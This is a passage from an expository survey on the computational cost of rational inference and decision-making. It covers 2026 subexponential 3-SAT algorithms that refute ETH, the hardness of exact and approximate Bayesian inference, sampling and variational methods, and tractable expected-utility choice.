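The exponent is smaller than n by a factor that grows without limit, though very slowly, so for every c > 0 the running time falls below 2^(cn) for large enough n. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the log log n factor disappears. Both companies also published proofs in Lean. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extends the speed-up beyond 3-SAT, showing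 that an ordinary program can simulate any nondeterministic computation of t steps in time 2^O(t/√log t).

OpenAI's paper contains two algorithms. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the first with a formula that also appeared above in connection with Roth's result:

(a or b) and (b or c)

We can count the formula's five satisfying assignments by scoring each clause 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, multiplying the two scores, and adding up the products over all assignments. The clauses share b, so we can't count each one separately and multiply the results. The algorithm instead replaces b in the second clause with a blend, (1 − T) × b + T × c. At T = 0 the formula is unchanged. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "c or c", so the clauses no longer share a variable and the total is the product of two separate counts, 3 × 1 = 3. If the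 score of "x or y" is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), the total at any T is 5 − 2T. Because this is linear in T, the value 3 and the slope −2 at T = 1 are enough to recover the 5 at T = 0.

For a large formula the total is a polynomial in T of high degree, so the algorithm needs its value and derivatives at several settings of T. At each setting, the variables divide into groups that affect one another only through a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true. For each combination of summary values, the algorithm counts within each group and multiplies the counts. Smaller groups need more summaries, and fewer settings of T require more derivatives, which are slow to compute because they bring back the links that the blend had removed. The proof shows how to keep the time for all these steps well below 2ⁿ. Treewidth still limits the simpler form of this algorithm, which Dias and Lima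 prove takes time at least exponential in √w.

Anthropic's algorithm works on a different sum, which Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calls the clique sum. There are K tables, and every pair of tables shares a string of bits. The strings that a table shares with the others determine which of its entries to use. The task is to compute

Z = sum over all strings of W1 × W2 × ... × WK

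where W1 is the chosen entry of the first table, and so on. To see how a formula leads to such a sum, divide its clauses into K groups. If no variable appears in more than two groups, which copies of the variables can ensure, the strings can carry the values of the variables that two groups share. Each table contains the number of ways to satisfy its group for given values of those variables, and Z is the number of satisfying assignments.

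The algorithm avoids a brute-force search through all the strings by rewriting the requirement that two tables agree on their shared string as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, each of which is quick to compute in its own order. It then merges groups of tables and applies the same method to the merged tables. Each level of this recursion squares the number of tables, which doubles log K, and in the best version it divides the exponent by √2. The exponent therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K, which produces the √log n in the final bound.

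### The same sum in inference

Chandrasekaran and colleagues write the total for a graphical model as

Z = sum over all values of the variables of the product of all the tables

A tensor network represents a sum of the same form as the clique sum, but it is drawn differently. The nodes in the graph of a Bayesian network or an image are variables, whereas the nodes in a tensor network are tables and the lines between them are the variables they share. Computing the sum is called contracting the network. *Tensor Contraction with ZX Calculus, a Graph-Theoretic Approach* (2026) proves that contracting a network one line at a time is the same as variable elimination on a graph that has a node for each line. The computation required is exponential in the treewidth of that graph. In the weather example, each day's table is a 2 × 2 matrix, and the forecaster was multiplying a vector by 99 matrices.

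The use of cancellation is new. When its tables contain probabilities, variable elimination only adds and multiplies non-negative numbers. For large K, any method that contracts the clique sum in a single order, without signed terms, needs at least about 2^(4S/9) steps, where S is the total number of shared bits. With signed sums, the 4/9 in the exponent falls towards zero as K grows. Strassle and Subercaseaux point out that OpenAI's second algorithm solves the more general problem of contracting tensor networks, not only 3-SAT.

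The algorithms therefore also speed up exact inference, at least in theory, because a posterior is a ratio of two counts, as shown earlier. If each variable in a network has at most a fixed number of parents, and each probability has a fixed number of binary digits, then the formulas whose satisfying assignments must be counted have a size proportional to the number of variables n. Exact inference then takes at most 2^O(n/√log n) steps, even if the treewidth is proportional to n.

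### What survives under the Satisfiability Hypothesis

The 2010 theorem is still a valid implication, but with ETH refuted it no longer gives any reason to believe its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true. The theorem establishes almost nothing for binary variables, because the factor f(G) can account for the whole running time, and nobody has turned the new algorithms into a fast enough method for networks whose variables have many values.

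Many other theorems are in the same position. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimated that the refutation could affect about 50 of his own papers, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. SH is the conjecture that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm decides the satisfiability of all formulas of length L in time O(2^(L^(1−ε))). The October algorithms don't refute SH, because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of n.

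Brunner et al. give a general rule for converting the old results into lower bounds on running time. If a polynomial-time reduction turns 3-SAT formulas of size s into instances of size about s^b, then under SH no algorithm solves the new problem in time 2^O(N^(1/b − ε)), where N is the size of the instance. Some of their bounds, omitting polynomial factors, are below.

| Problem | Ruled out under ETH | Ruled out under SH |
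|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^o(n) | 2^O(n^(1−ε)) |
| Computing the treewidth of a graph with n nodes | 2^o(n) | 2^O(n^(1−ε)) |
| Planar 3-SAT with n variables | 2^o(√n) | 2^O(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Colouring a graph of treewidth w with as few colours as possible | 2^o(w log w) | 2^O(w^(1−ε)) |

The same rule applies to inference. Cooper's reduction produces a network whose size is proportional to that of the formula, and a network's treewidth w is always less than its number of nodes. So under SH, no algorithm performs exact inference on all networks in time 2^O(w^(1−ε)) times a polynomial. Variable elimination takes about 2ʷ time, which leaves little room for improvement.

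SH is too coarse to distinguish logarithmic factors in the exponent, as the last row of the table shows. The refutation also showed that the Strong ETH is false. Researchers had used the Strong ETH to prove that even the base of the exponential in treewidth was optimal for many problems, and *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* (2026) points to weaker hypotheses that can replace it. SH is also a conjecture, and according to *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), theorists disagree about whether its equivalent for 3-SAT, Weak ETH, is reasonable. Brunner and colleagues list weaker conjectures to use if SH fails.

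### Rebuilding the treewidth theorem

No paper published by early December appears to have restated the 2010 theorem under a new assumption. However, the older theorem of Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha does not depend on ETH, and it is stronger in one respect. It shows that, for yes-or-no variables, every family of graphs with growing treewidth has some choice of tables for which inference time grows faster than any polynomial in the treewidth.

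The proof uses grids. Inference is hard on planar graphs, every large enough grid contains any given planar graph, and every graph of large enough treewidth contains a large grid. Here, one graph "contains" another if deleting nodes and edges and merging adjacent nodes turns the first into the second. A suitable choice of tables turns an inference problem on the smaller graph into one on the larger graph. For example, a table that forces two variables to be equal has the same effect as merging them.

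The proof originally assumed that the treewidth needed to guarantee a grid of a given size grows only polynomially with that size. Chekuri and Chuzhoy have since proved this, as *New Limits of Treewidth-based tractability in Optimization* (2018) notes. The proof now assumes only that randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. ETH was needed only for sharper versions that specified how fast the running time grows.

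A recent paper makes it possible to recover the rate as well. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, re-derives many results from the conjecture FPT ≠ W[1], which implies that no algorithm finds a k-node clique in an n-node graph in time F(k) × n^c, for any computable function F and constant c. One result concerns colouring a graph's nodes with three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. If the conjecture holds, no algorithm does this in time 2^o(w) times a polynomial, excluding algorithms for which the point where the saving begins is uncomputable.

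The bound for colouring also applies to inference, even when no variable has more than three values. A Bayesian network can encode the colouring problem by giving each node of the graph one of three colours at random and adding, for each edge, a variable that is true if the colours at its two ends differ. The probability that all these edge variables are true is above zero exactly when a valid colouring exists. Joining the two parents of each edge variable only reproduces an edge of the original graph, so the treewidth doesn't change unless it was below two. The running time of variable elimination matches the bound up to a constant in the exponent.

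The original theorem, with its many-valued variables, follows from Szeider's k × k Clique Hypothesis, another conjecture that Molter discusses. The hypothesis is that no algorithm can find cliques in time F(k) × n^o(k). Searching for a clique is a constraint problem with k variables, each of which takes a node as its value, and the 2010 reduction turns this problem into a network with treewidth close to k. An inference algorithm that beat the theorem's time bound would therefore find cliques faster than the hypothesis allows.

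All these results concern algorithms that must work for any numbers in the tables. Particular numbers can make inference fast at any treewidth. In some models of magnets on a planar grid, for example, the tables only give more weight to neighbours that agree, and none favours one value of a single variable over another. Michael Fisher showed in 1966 how to reduce the sum for such a model to a problem that can be solved with determinants, so the computation is fast even on a very large grid.

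### When the new algorithms would be faster

Majdoddin estimates that, for general 3-SAT, Anthropic's algorithm as published beats the best earlier ones only beyond about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. His own improvements lower this crossover to about 2^(8.6 billion), a number that would take about a gigabyte to write in binary. The observable universe has only around 2²⁶⁶ atoms. For formulas with one clause per variable, his changes lower the crossover from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. For OpenAI's second algorithm on the same kind of formula, he estimates a crossover of about 2^(44 billion) clauses. Dias and Lima compared that algorithm with brute force instead, and found that for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, its proof guarantees no gain until the number of variables and clauses exceeds 2^(1 billion).

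Better constants alone won't make these methods usable. Majdoddin proved that, by his way of estimating the computation required, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain any advantage on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. A practical method would need a different kind of recursion, in which the exponent falls much faster as the number of tables grows. Impagliazzo told AFP that he expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone, but that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough and might eventually lead to better tools for data analysis.

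## Whether approximation removes the difficulty of inference

An agent that can't compute a posterior exactly can try to estimate it. Neyman (2024) notes in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that physicists, biologists and public-health researchers use approximate inference extensively. Whether approximation avoids the hardness of exact inference depends on how much error the agent can accept and how improbable its evidence is.

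### Absolute and relative error

Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, distinguishes two ways of measuring error. An estimate q of a probability p has an absolute error below ε if

p − ε < q < p + ε

and a relative error below ε if

p / (1 + ε) < q < p × (1 + ε)

If a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of failing this year, an estimate of zero has a tiny absolute error but fails every relative bound. A relative error below 1 would put the estimate between one in two million and two in a million. A small relative error guarantees a small absolute error, because probabilities never exceed 1, but a small absolute error does not guarantee a small relative error when the probability itself is small.

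### Sampling and rare evidence

The simplest method, forward sampling, runs the network as a simulation. The program picks a value for each variable without parents according to its table, then does the same for their children, and so on. It repeats this many times and reports how often the event happened. By Chebyshev's inequality, 50,000 samples are enough to estimate any unconditional probability to within 0.01 at least 95% of the time. This number doesn't depend on how many variables the network has, though each sample takes longer to draw in a larger network.

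This doesn't contradict Cooper's theorem. In his network for a formula with 300 variables, whether the formula is satisfiable can depend on whether a probability is zero or 2⁻³⁰⁰, and an estimate within 0.01 can't distinguish the two. Guaranteeing an estimate within any fixed factor of the true probability is NP-hard, because such an estimate is zero only when the probability is zero and would therefore show whether the formula is satisfiable.

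Agents usually want probabilities conditional on evidence, and rejection sampling estimates these by discarding every sample that contradicts the evidence. In the doctor's example, 585 of every 10,000 simulated patients test positive, so she keeps about one sample in 17. If the evidence has a probability of one in a billion, an agent must draw about 50 trillion samples to keep 50,000, which takes 19 months at a million samples a second. Evidence this improbable is common, since any particular set of results from thirty independent yes-or-no findings, each with a probability of one half, has a joint probability of about one in a billion.

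Another method, likelihood weighting, keeps every sample. The program fixes the observed variables at their observed values, samples the rest, and weights each sample by how probable it makes the evidence. A sick patient who tests positive gets a weight of 0.9 and a healthy one 0.05, and the sick patients' share of the total weight converges to the correct 15.4%. But if a disease affects one person in a billion and nothing else causes a positive test, a million samples will almost certainly all have weight zero, and it may be unclear whether more samples would help. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that it is NP-hard to determine whether any finite number of samples would be enough for a relative bound, since this depends on whether the probability is above zero.

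### The hardness theorems

In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate conditional probabilities for every Bayesian network to within any fixed absolute error below 1/2. No randomised polynomial-time algorithm can do so with a success rate above 1/2 either, unless, as Huggins explains, such algorithms can solve every problem in NP. A program that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 1/2, so under these assumptions no efficient algorithm can guarantee anything better than this useless answer. According to Kwisthout, the theorem holds even with one observed variable and at most three parents per variable.

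We can derive the deterministic version by changing the coin b that earlier proved Bayesian updating NP-hard. The evidence E was true if either b or the final node of Cooper's network was true. Instead of a fair coin, let b be true with probability r = 4⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of variables in the formula. If the final node has probability p, then

P(b | E) = r / (r + (1 − r) × p)

If the formula is unsatisfiable, p is zero and the posterior is exactly 1. If it is satisfiable, p is at least 2⁻ⁿ, so the posterior is at most 2⁻ⁿ. With 300 variables, the posterior is either 1 or less than 10⁻⁹⁰, so an estimate within 0.49 of it would show whether the formula is satisfiable. The construction depends on rare evidence, since E has probability 4⁻ⁿ when the formula is unsatisfiable. When the evidence is reasonably probable, rejection sampling gives a small absolute error in polynomial time.

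Roth proved a stronger result for relative error. Approximating a probability to within a factor of 2 to the power of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for any ε > 0, even in networks with a restricted structure. That factor is close to the trivial factor of 2ⁿ, which covers the whole range from one satisfying assignment to all of them.

The formula (a or b) and (b or c) helps to explain why such a crude estimate can still be hard. At most two of its variables, a and c, can be false together. For formulas of this kind in general, finding the largest number of variables that can be false together is the clique problem in another form, so it is NP-hard. Now replace each variable with ten copies, and each clause with 100 clauses, one for each pair of copies. A variable now counts as false if at least one of its copies is false, which can happen in 1,023 ways. The number of satisfying assignments is therefore

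1 + 3 × 1,023 + 1,023² = 1,049,599

The last term dominates, so we can tell that the largest number is two even from an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten. With more copies, much cruder estimates are enough.

Approximation makes counting easier if a solver for NP problems is available. A randomised program can then approximate a count to within any fixed factor in polynomial time, while exact counting is thought to remain hard even with the solver. Chakraborty et al. argue in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* that this is the only kind of relaxation that provably makes counting easier.

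### Networks without extreme probabilities

Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, showed that a variant of likelihood weighting works efficiently when a network has no extreme probabilities. They state this condition using the network's local variance bound, which is the largest ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that any value of a variable has across all combinations of the variable's parents' values. In the doctor's network, a positive test has probability 0.9 or 0.05, so the bound is 18. Cooper's networks have no finite bound because their tables contain zeros.

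If the bound grows at most polynomially with the size of the network, and the number of observed variables is fixed, the algorithm achieves any fixed relative error in polynomial time. The number of observations matters because, in likelihood weighting for example, each one can increase the variation in the sample weights. With one test, the weights differ by a factor of up to 18, but with ten tests they can differ by a factor of 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion, so a few rare samples may account for most of the total weight.

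Without a limit on the number of observations, guaranteeing any absolute error below 1/2 is again NP-hard for every local variance bound above 1, because many weak observations can together produce near certainty. Huggins's conclusion that determinism is "the enemy" therefore needs a qualification, since an agent that makes many observations can face the same difficulty in a network with no deterministic relationships.

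### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) doesn't draw each sample from scratch. It takes a random walk through the possible states of the world, designed so that in the long run the walk spends time in each state in proportion to its posterior probability. In the standard version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the program proposes a move from state x to state y and accepts it with probability

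min(1, π(y) q(y, x) / (π(x) q(x, y)))

Here π is the posterior and q(x, y) is the probability of proposing y from x. The rule uses only the ratio of two posteriors, so P(E) cancels and the program never has to calculate it. Suppose there are two explanations, A is three times as probable as B, and the program always proposes the one it is not at. It accepts every move from B to A and a third of the moves from A to B, so it spends three quarters of its time at A, which equals A's posterior probability.

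The samples are reliable only once the walk has mixed, meaning that its distribution is close to the posterior. Mixing can take exponentially long. In the 30-by-30 image model from the previous section, suppose each pair of adjacent pixels that differ makes an image ten times less probable. Mostly white images then have nearly half the probability, and so do mostly black ones. A walk that changes one pixel at a time must pass through a half-black image to get from one group to the other. Any such image has at least 30 differing pairs, so it is at most 10⁻³⁰ times as probable as an all-white one. A walk that starts white will in practice never reach the black images, and the program will assign mostly white images a probability near 1 instead of about one half.

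Exact inference is feasible for this model, since variable elimination takes only a few trillion steps. Slow mixing therefore doesn't prove that an inference problem is hard, because it can also result from the choice of moves.

For continuous variables, the difficulty of approximate inference depends largely on the number of peaks in the posterior. Zhou (2025), in *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition*, notes that many algorithms take only polynomial time on log-concave distributions, which have a single peak, but that simple random walks converge slowly on mixtures of several such distributions. Langevin methods, which follow the slope of the log-probability uphill while adding noise, can also be slow on mixtures. Parulekar, Rout and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo*,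 explain that even for a mixture of two bell curves, the constant governing the speed of these methods can shrink exponentially with the distance between the curves.

### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The agent chooses a family of simple distributions and looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior, usually as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

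KL(q ‖ P) = sum over all x of q(x) × log(q(x) / P(x | E))

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. *Fixed-form variational posterior approximation through stochastic linear regression* (2013) explains that the method needs the posterior only up to a constant factor. The unknown P(E) adds the same amount to the divergence for every q, so it can be left out of the search.

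A common family, called mean-field, treats all the variables as independent. Suppose a detective knows that two suspects are either both guilty or both innocent, and considers the two possibilities equally likely. If q gives each suspect an independent 50% chance of guilt, it puts a quarter of its probability on the impossible case in which only the first is guilty, so the divergence is infinite. The best independent distributions put all their probability on one possibility, either that both are guilty or that both are innocent, and each has a divergence of log 2. So even a search that finds the best member of the family would leave the detective certain of one possibility, although the two are equally likely.

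*The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference* gives two conditions for success. The family of distributions must contain a good approximation, and the method must find it. The detective's family does not meet the first condition. A richer family can fix this, but the search may then stop at a local optimum. Bonnevie, in *Approximate inference for bayesian nonparametrics on a computational budget*, points out that both MCMC and variational inference improve their approximations locally, so both can miss the global structure of a posterior with many peaks.

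### Recent guarantees and their conditions

Researchers have recently proved that several approximate methods work under particular conditions. One is simulated tempering, in which a random walk moves between the posterior and flattened versions of it. The walk crosses the low-probability regions between peaks while the distribution is flat, then returns to the posterior. For mixtures of log-concave peaks of the same shape that differ only in location, Zhou proved that the running time is polynomial in the number of dimensions d, the distance D between peaks, and log(1/ε), where ε is the error. With a simple random walk at each level of flattening and everything else fixed, the number of steps grows as d² × (log D)² × log(1/ε).

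The assumption about shape is important. Suppose a distribution in 100 dimensions has two equally probable bell-shaped peaks, one half as wide as the other in every direction. Tempering by taking the square root of the density leaves the narrow peak with only about 2⁻⁵⁰ of the probability, so the walk almost never finds it. *Time-complexity of sampling from a multimodal distribution using sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) cites an earlier proof that tempering slows exponentially with dimension when the peaks have different variances. It also gives polynomial bounds for an alternative that moves a population of samples through a series of distributions and reweights them along the way.

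Other guarantees assume a warm start, meaning that the algorithm begins with a distribution not too far from the target distribution. *High-probability Uniform Mixing via Dobrushin Contraction and Accelerated Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a bound for a Langevin method that grows only as the fourth root of the number of dimensions, if the quality of the start and the other parameters are fixed. For posteriors with many peaks, *Sampling from multimodal distributions with warm starts* (2025) analyses an algorithm that begins with a set of warm starting points.

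*Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025) illustrates how much a rough initial estimate can help. Let f be a function that is easy to compute but takes exponential time to reverse, like those used in cryptography. An agent sees a noisy version of f(s) and wants a sample from its posterior over s. Any accurate sample would reveal s, so sampling is as hard as reversing f. But if the agent already has a rough estimate that singles out the right s, the remaining posterior is approximately a single bell curve, which is easy to sample. The difficulty may be confined to finding the right region. A network trained in advance to propose answers (amortised inference) might supply such an estimate.

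Parulekar and colleagues instead weaken the goal. They study diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages, and ask how to make the output fit a measurement such as a blurred photograph. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and produces samples close, in KL divergence, to the posterior for a slightly blurred prior. The samples are also close to the true posterior in Fisher divergence, which compares the slopes of the two log-densities. The Fisher guarantee alone is of little use to the doctor, who needs the relative probability of "sick" and "healthy", because slopes carry almost no information about how much probability each peak has. The KL guarantee helps with the relative probabilities, but only for the blurred prior.

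*Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* (2026) proves that, even without a measurement, a diffusion sampler with any polynomial budget must query the model at about √d different noise levels, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best known methods need about d queries.

Guarantees for variational inference mostly concern accuracy, not running time. *Consistency of variational inference for Besov priors in non-linear inverse problems* (2025) proves that, as data accumulate, variational posteriors can approach the truth as fast as exact ones, up to a logarithmic factor. *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (2026) gives a general account of when a target's symmetries ensure that the approximation gets statistics such as the mean right. Symmetry alone isn't enough. The detective's posterior is symmetric between guilt and innocence, but both of the best approximations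 have the wrong mean. Proving that the best member of a family is accurate also doesn't provide a fast way to find it.

### Restricting the inputs

Cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian have often responded to the objection that Bayesian inference is intractable by proposing that people only approximate it. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij reply that approximation alone doesn't make a computation tractable. Their main example is the problem of finding the most probable explanation. Finding an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum is still NP-hard, and so is finding one with probability at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1.

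Yet programmers often see approximate algorithms run quickly and give good answers. According to Kwisthout and colleagues, this happens only on inputs for which the computation is tractable. They recommend that theorists state the input restrictions they assume, such as low treewidth, and prove that these make the computation tractable. *Theory Before the Test* gives the example of an animal choosing where to forage. If the animal considers at most five sites, the problem is tractable, and the theory also predicts that performance should break down when there are more.

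"Approximate" can also mean several things. In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij distinguish three kinds of approximate explanation: those almost as probable as the best one, those that resemble it, and those likely to be it. An explanation can meet one of these definitions and fail the others. For example, a diagnosis that matches the best explanation on nine of ten conditions resembles it closely, but its probability is zero if its answer for the tenth is impossible.

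Kwisthout and van Rooij also consider the common defence that a few samples are enough for most decisions. They examine a method that samples the unobserved background variables at random, finds the most probable explanation for each sample, and takes a majority vote. With two explanations, one of which wins in 90% of cases, five samples pick the winner more than 99% of the time. If it wins in only 51%, the same reliability takes more than 13,000 samples, and in a large network the winning margin can be exponentially small. They show that the method is tractable if the background variables seldom change the winner, the treewidth is low and each variable has few values. They argue that human beliefs may meet these conditions, citing evidence that low treewidth helps to prevent overfitting, but they know of no direct test of how often background variables change the winner.

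### Predictive processing

Predictive processing is a theory of how the brain might carry out approximate Bayesian inference. It describes the brain as a hierarchy of causal models in which each level predicts activity at the level below. Differences between predictions and input travel back up and lead to revised hypotheses. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that this arrangement makes Bayesian inference tractable.

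Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2012) object in *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?* that the brain still has to find the most probable causes of its input at each level, which is intractable for arbitrary causal models, even approximately. Simple models avoid the problem, but they may be too simple for tasks such as working out another person's intentions. For example, whether a man holding a scalpel means to heal or to hurt can depend on the location, the patient's health, the man's mood and how these interact. With models that complex, fast heuristics can get stuck on explanations arbitrarily far from the best one.

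The difficulty extends to every other step of the theory except calculating the prediction error, which is easy. It is NP-hard to generate a prediction, update a hypothesis, revise a model, choose what to observe next or choose an action that would reduce the error, even when every variable has two values and a level has only one hypothesis variable and one prediction variable. Updating a hypothesis is hard even if the prediction error is arbitrarily small, which undercuts the idea that the brain saves effort by processing only the errors.

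These results leave open whether the brain is Bayesian, because prediction and hypothesis updating become tractable when treewidth is low, each variable has few values and there are few variables to predict or explain. With two values per variable, eight variables to predict and a treewidth of five, prediction takes time proportional to 2⁸ × 2⁵ = 8,192 times the size of the network. Nobody has established whether the brain's models meet these conditions. Levy (2023) goes further, arguing in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational* that, on a reasonable understanding of approximation, viewing the mind as approximating Bayesian rationality is mistaken.

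### Decisions without an error bound

One reply is that useful decisions rarely need a guaranteed error bound. Parulekar and colleagues suggest that exact posterior sampling may be "a more difficult goal than we really need to achieve". The doctor's decision supports this. Treatment changes her expected utility by 90p − 10, where p is the probability of disease. An estimate within 0.01 of p can lead her to the wrong choice only if p is within 0.01 of the treatment threshold, 1/9, and that choice lowers her expected utility by at most 0.9 points on her 100-point scale. When p is far from the threshold, much larger errors don't change her decision.

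Chakraborty et al. define this tolerance precisely with two thresholds. The doctor might require a correct answer only when the risk is below 8% or above 15%, and accept either answer in between. They show that this allows efficient decisions in practice, given a solver for NP problems.

But tolerating error doesn't remove the difficulty in the worst case. In the network with the biased coin, the posterior is either 1 or almost 0, so widening the gap between thresholds doesn't make the question easy, and a wrong answer could cause the largest possible loss. The reply therefore works only if such cases are rare among the decisions an agent faces. The success of approximate inference in science suggests that they often are, though researchers also tend to choose models their software can handle.

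An agent without a guarantee also needs a way to notice failures. A random walk stuck among the white images gives steady, consistent answers, as a well-mixed one would. Weather forecasters can soon compare each forecast with the weather. Neyman reports that numerical forecasts more than ten days ahead do worse than historical averages, so forecasters know roughly when to stop relying on them. But an agent estimating the risk of a rare disaster may get no such feedback until the disaster happens.

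## Choosing and planning for maximum expected utility

An agent with exact probabilities and utilities still has to find the action with the highest expected utility. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, point out that this can be difficult even when the probabilities and utilities are easy to compute. One common reason is that an action often consists of many smaller choices.

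### Choosing a bundle

Suppose a relief agency has $10 million to spend on four projects, and it knows how many lives each would save on average.

| Project | Cost ($ million) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 66 |
| B | 5 | 50 |
| C | 5 | 50 |
| D | 4 | 32 |

Project A saves the most lives per dollar. If the agency funds projects in order of value for money, it pays for A, can't then afford B or C, and spends the rest on D. A and D together save 98 lives, but B and C would save 100. The agency can easily check all 16 combinations of four projects, but not all the combinations of dozens. Choosing the set of projects that saves the most lives within a budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

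The knapsack problem is one of the easiest NP-hard problems. An agency choosing which projects to fund with a budget of 10 million faces this problem. If all costs are whole millions, the agency can build a table of the best result for each budget from 0 to 10 million, adding one project at a time. The number of steps is roughly the number of projects times the budget in millions, so this method becomes slow only when the costs have many digits. A program can get within 1% of the best result in polynomial time by rounding the projects' values.

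The relief agency's values add up, but Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, gives an example in which the values of individual items don't. A diner at a salad bar can rate each ingredient separately and take the ones she likes in a single pass, but she may end up with a bad combination, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. If she considers combinations instead, 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 salads, and imagining one per second takes 34 years. If imagining a salad is her only way to learn how it tastes, no algorithm can guarantee finding the best one without imagining them all, even if P = NP, because any salad she skips might be the best. If her utility function has a short formula, an algorithm can also use the formula itself and may not need to evaluate every salad.

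### Camara's theorem

*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) examines which utility functions an agent can maximise quickly. The agent makes n choices, each from its own short list of gambles. For example, an investor might choose how much to put into each of n assets. No budget links the choices, so every combination is allowed, but the gambles can be correlated. Camara calls the agent's choices rational if they maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function, and tractable if an algorithm can make them in time polynomial in the length of the options' description.

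Suppose also that the agent's preferences are symmetric, meaning that it doesn't care which of the n choices produces which outcome. Camara proved that, if P ≠ NP, its choices can be both rational and tractable only if its utility function is a sum with one term for each choice:

u(x1, ..., xn) = u1(x1) + ... + un(xn)

An agent with such a utility function can make each choice without considering the others, a habit that economists call narrow choice bracketing.

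An agent that makes each choice separately can fail to maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent can eat only one fruit before the rest spoil, so its utility is 1 if it gets any fruit and 0 otherwise. It must choose one ticket for an apple and one for a pear. Each ticket wins on either heads or tails, and a single coin toss settles both. Choosing heads for the apple and tails for the pear guarantees a fruit, while choosing heads for both gives only a 50% chance. But the two apple tickets are equally good by themselves, and so are the two pear tickets, so an agent that considers each fruit separately may choose heads for both.

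With more than two possible states of the world, this kind of hedging can encode logic. Take four clauses:

(a or b), (not a or b), (a or not b), (not a or not b)

Each clause corresponds to one of four equally likely states. For fruit a, the "true" ticket gives the agent the fruit in the two states whose clauses contain "a", and the "false" ticket does so in the two whose clauses contain "not a". The tickets for fruit b work the same way. The agent therefore gets at least one fruit whenever its choices satisfy the state's clause, so its expected utility is the fraction of clauses satisfied. In this example every combination of tickets satisfies three clauses, so expected utility is 0.75. But with hundreds of variables, satisfying as many two-term clauses as possible is NP-hard, so maximising expected utility is too. Camara proves that a similar construction works for every symmetric utility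 function that isn't a sum of separate terms.

If an investor cares only about her total income, her utility function is f(x1 + ... + xn), which splits into separate terms only if f is a straight line. So if her choices are tractable and maximise expected utility, she must be indifferent to risk.

Without symmetry, an agent can take some connections between choices into account. For example, someone deciding where to live and whether to buy sunscreen or a winter coat can plan her purchases for each city and then choose the city. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. He draws a graph whose nodes are the choices, with an edge between any two that the agent can't value separately. The graph's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest set of mutually connected nodes that one can produce by deleting nodes and edges and merging neighbours. If this number grows no faster than log n, dynamic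 choice bracketing finds the best combination in polynomial time, given extra information ("advice") that depends only on the size of the problem.

Camara also proved the converse, that maximisation is intractable if the Hadwiger number grows faster than log n. But the proof assumed a stronger form of ETH that also covers algorithms with advice, and this assumption failed when ETH was refuted in October 2026. Part of the result survives, because the reduction turns a fast maximiser into a fast algorithm for satisfying two-term clauses, with as many variables as the Hadwiger number. So if maximisation is tractable, the Hadwiger number cannot grow as fast as any fixed power of n, unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm with advice. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis also holds for algorithms with advice, the same reduction rules out growth as fast as (log n)^(1+δ) for any δ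 > 0, which is close to the original theorem.

### When breaking the axioms does better

Suppose an agent wants to maximise the expected square root of its total income. It can't do this exactly in polynomial time if P ≠ NP. It could instead behave as if it had another utility function that is easier to maximise, which would keep its choices consistent with the expected utility axioms. Or it could use an approximation that doesn't maximise any utility function.

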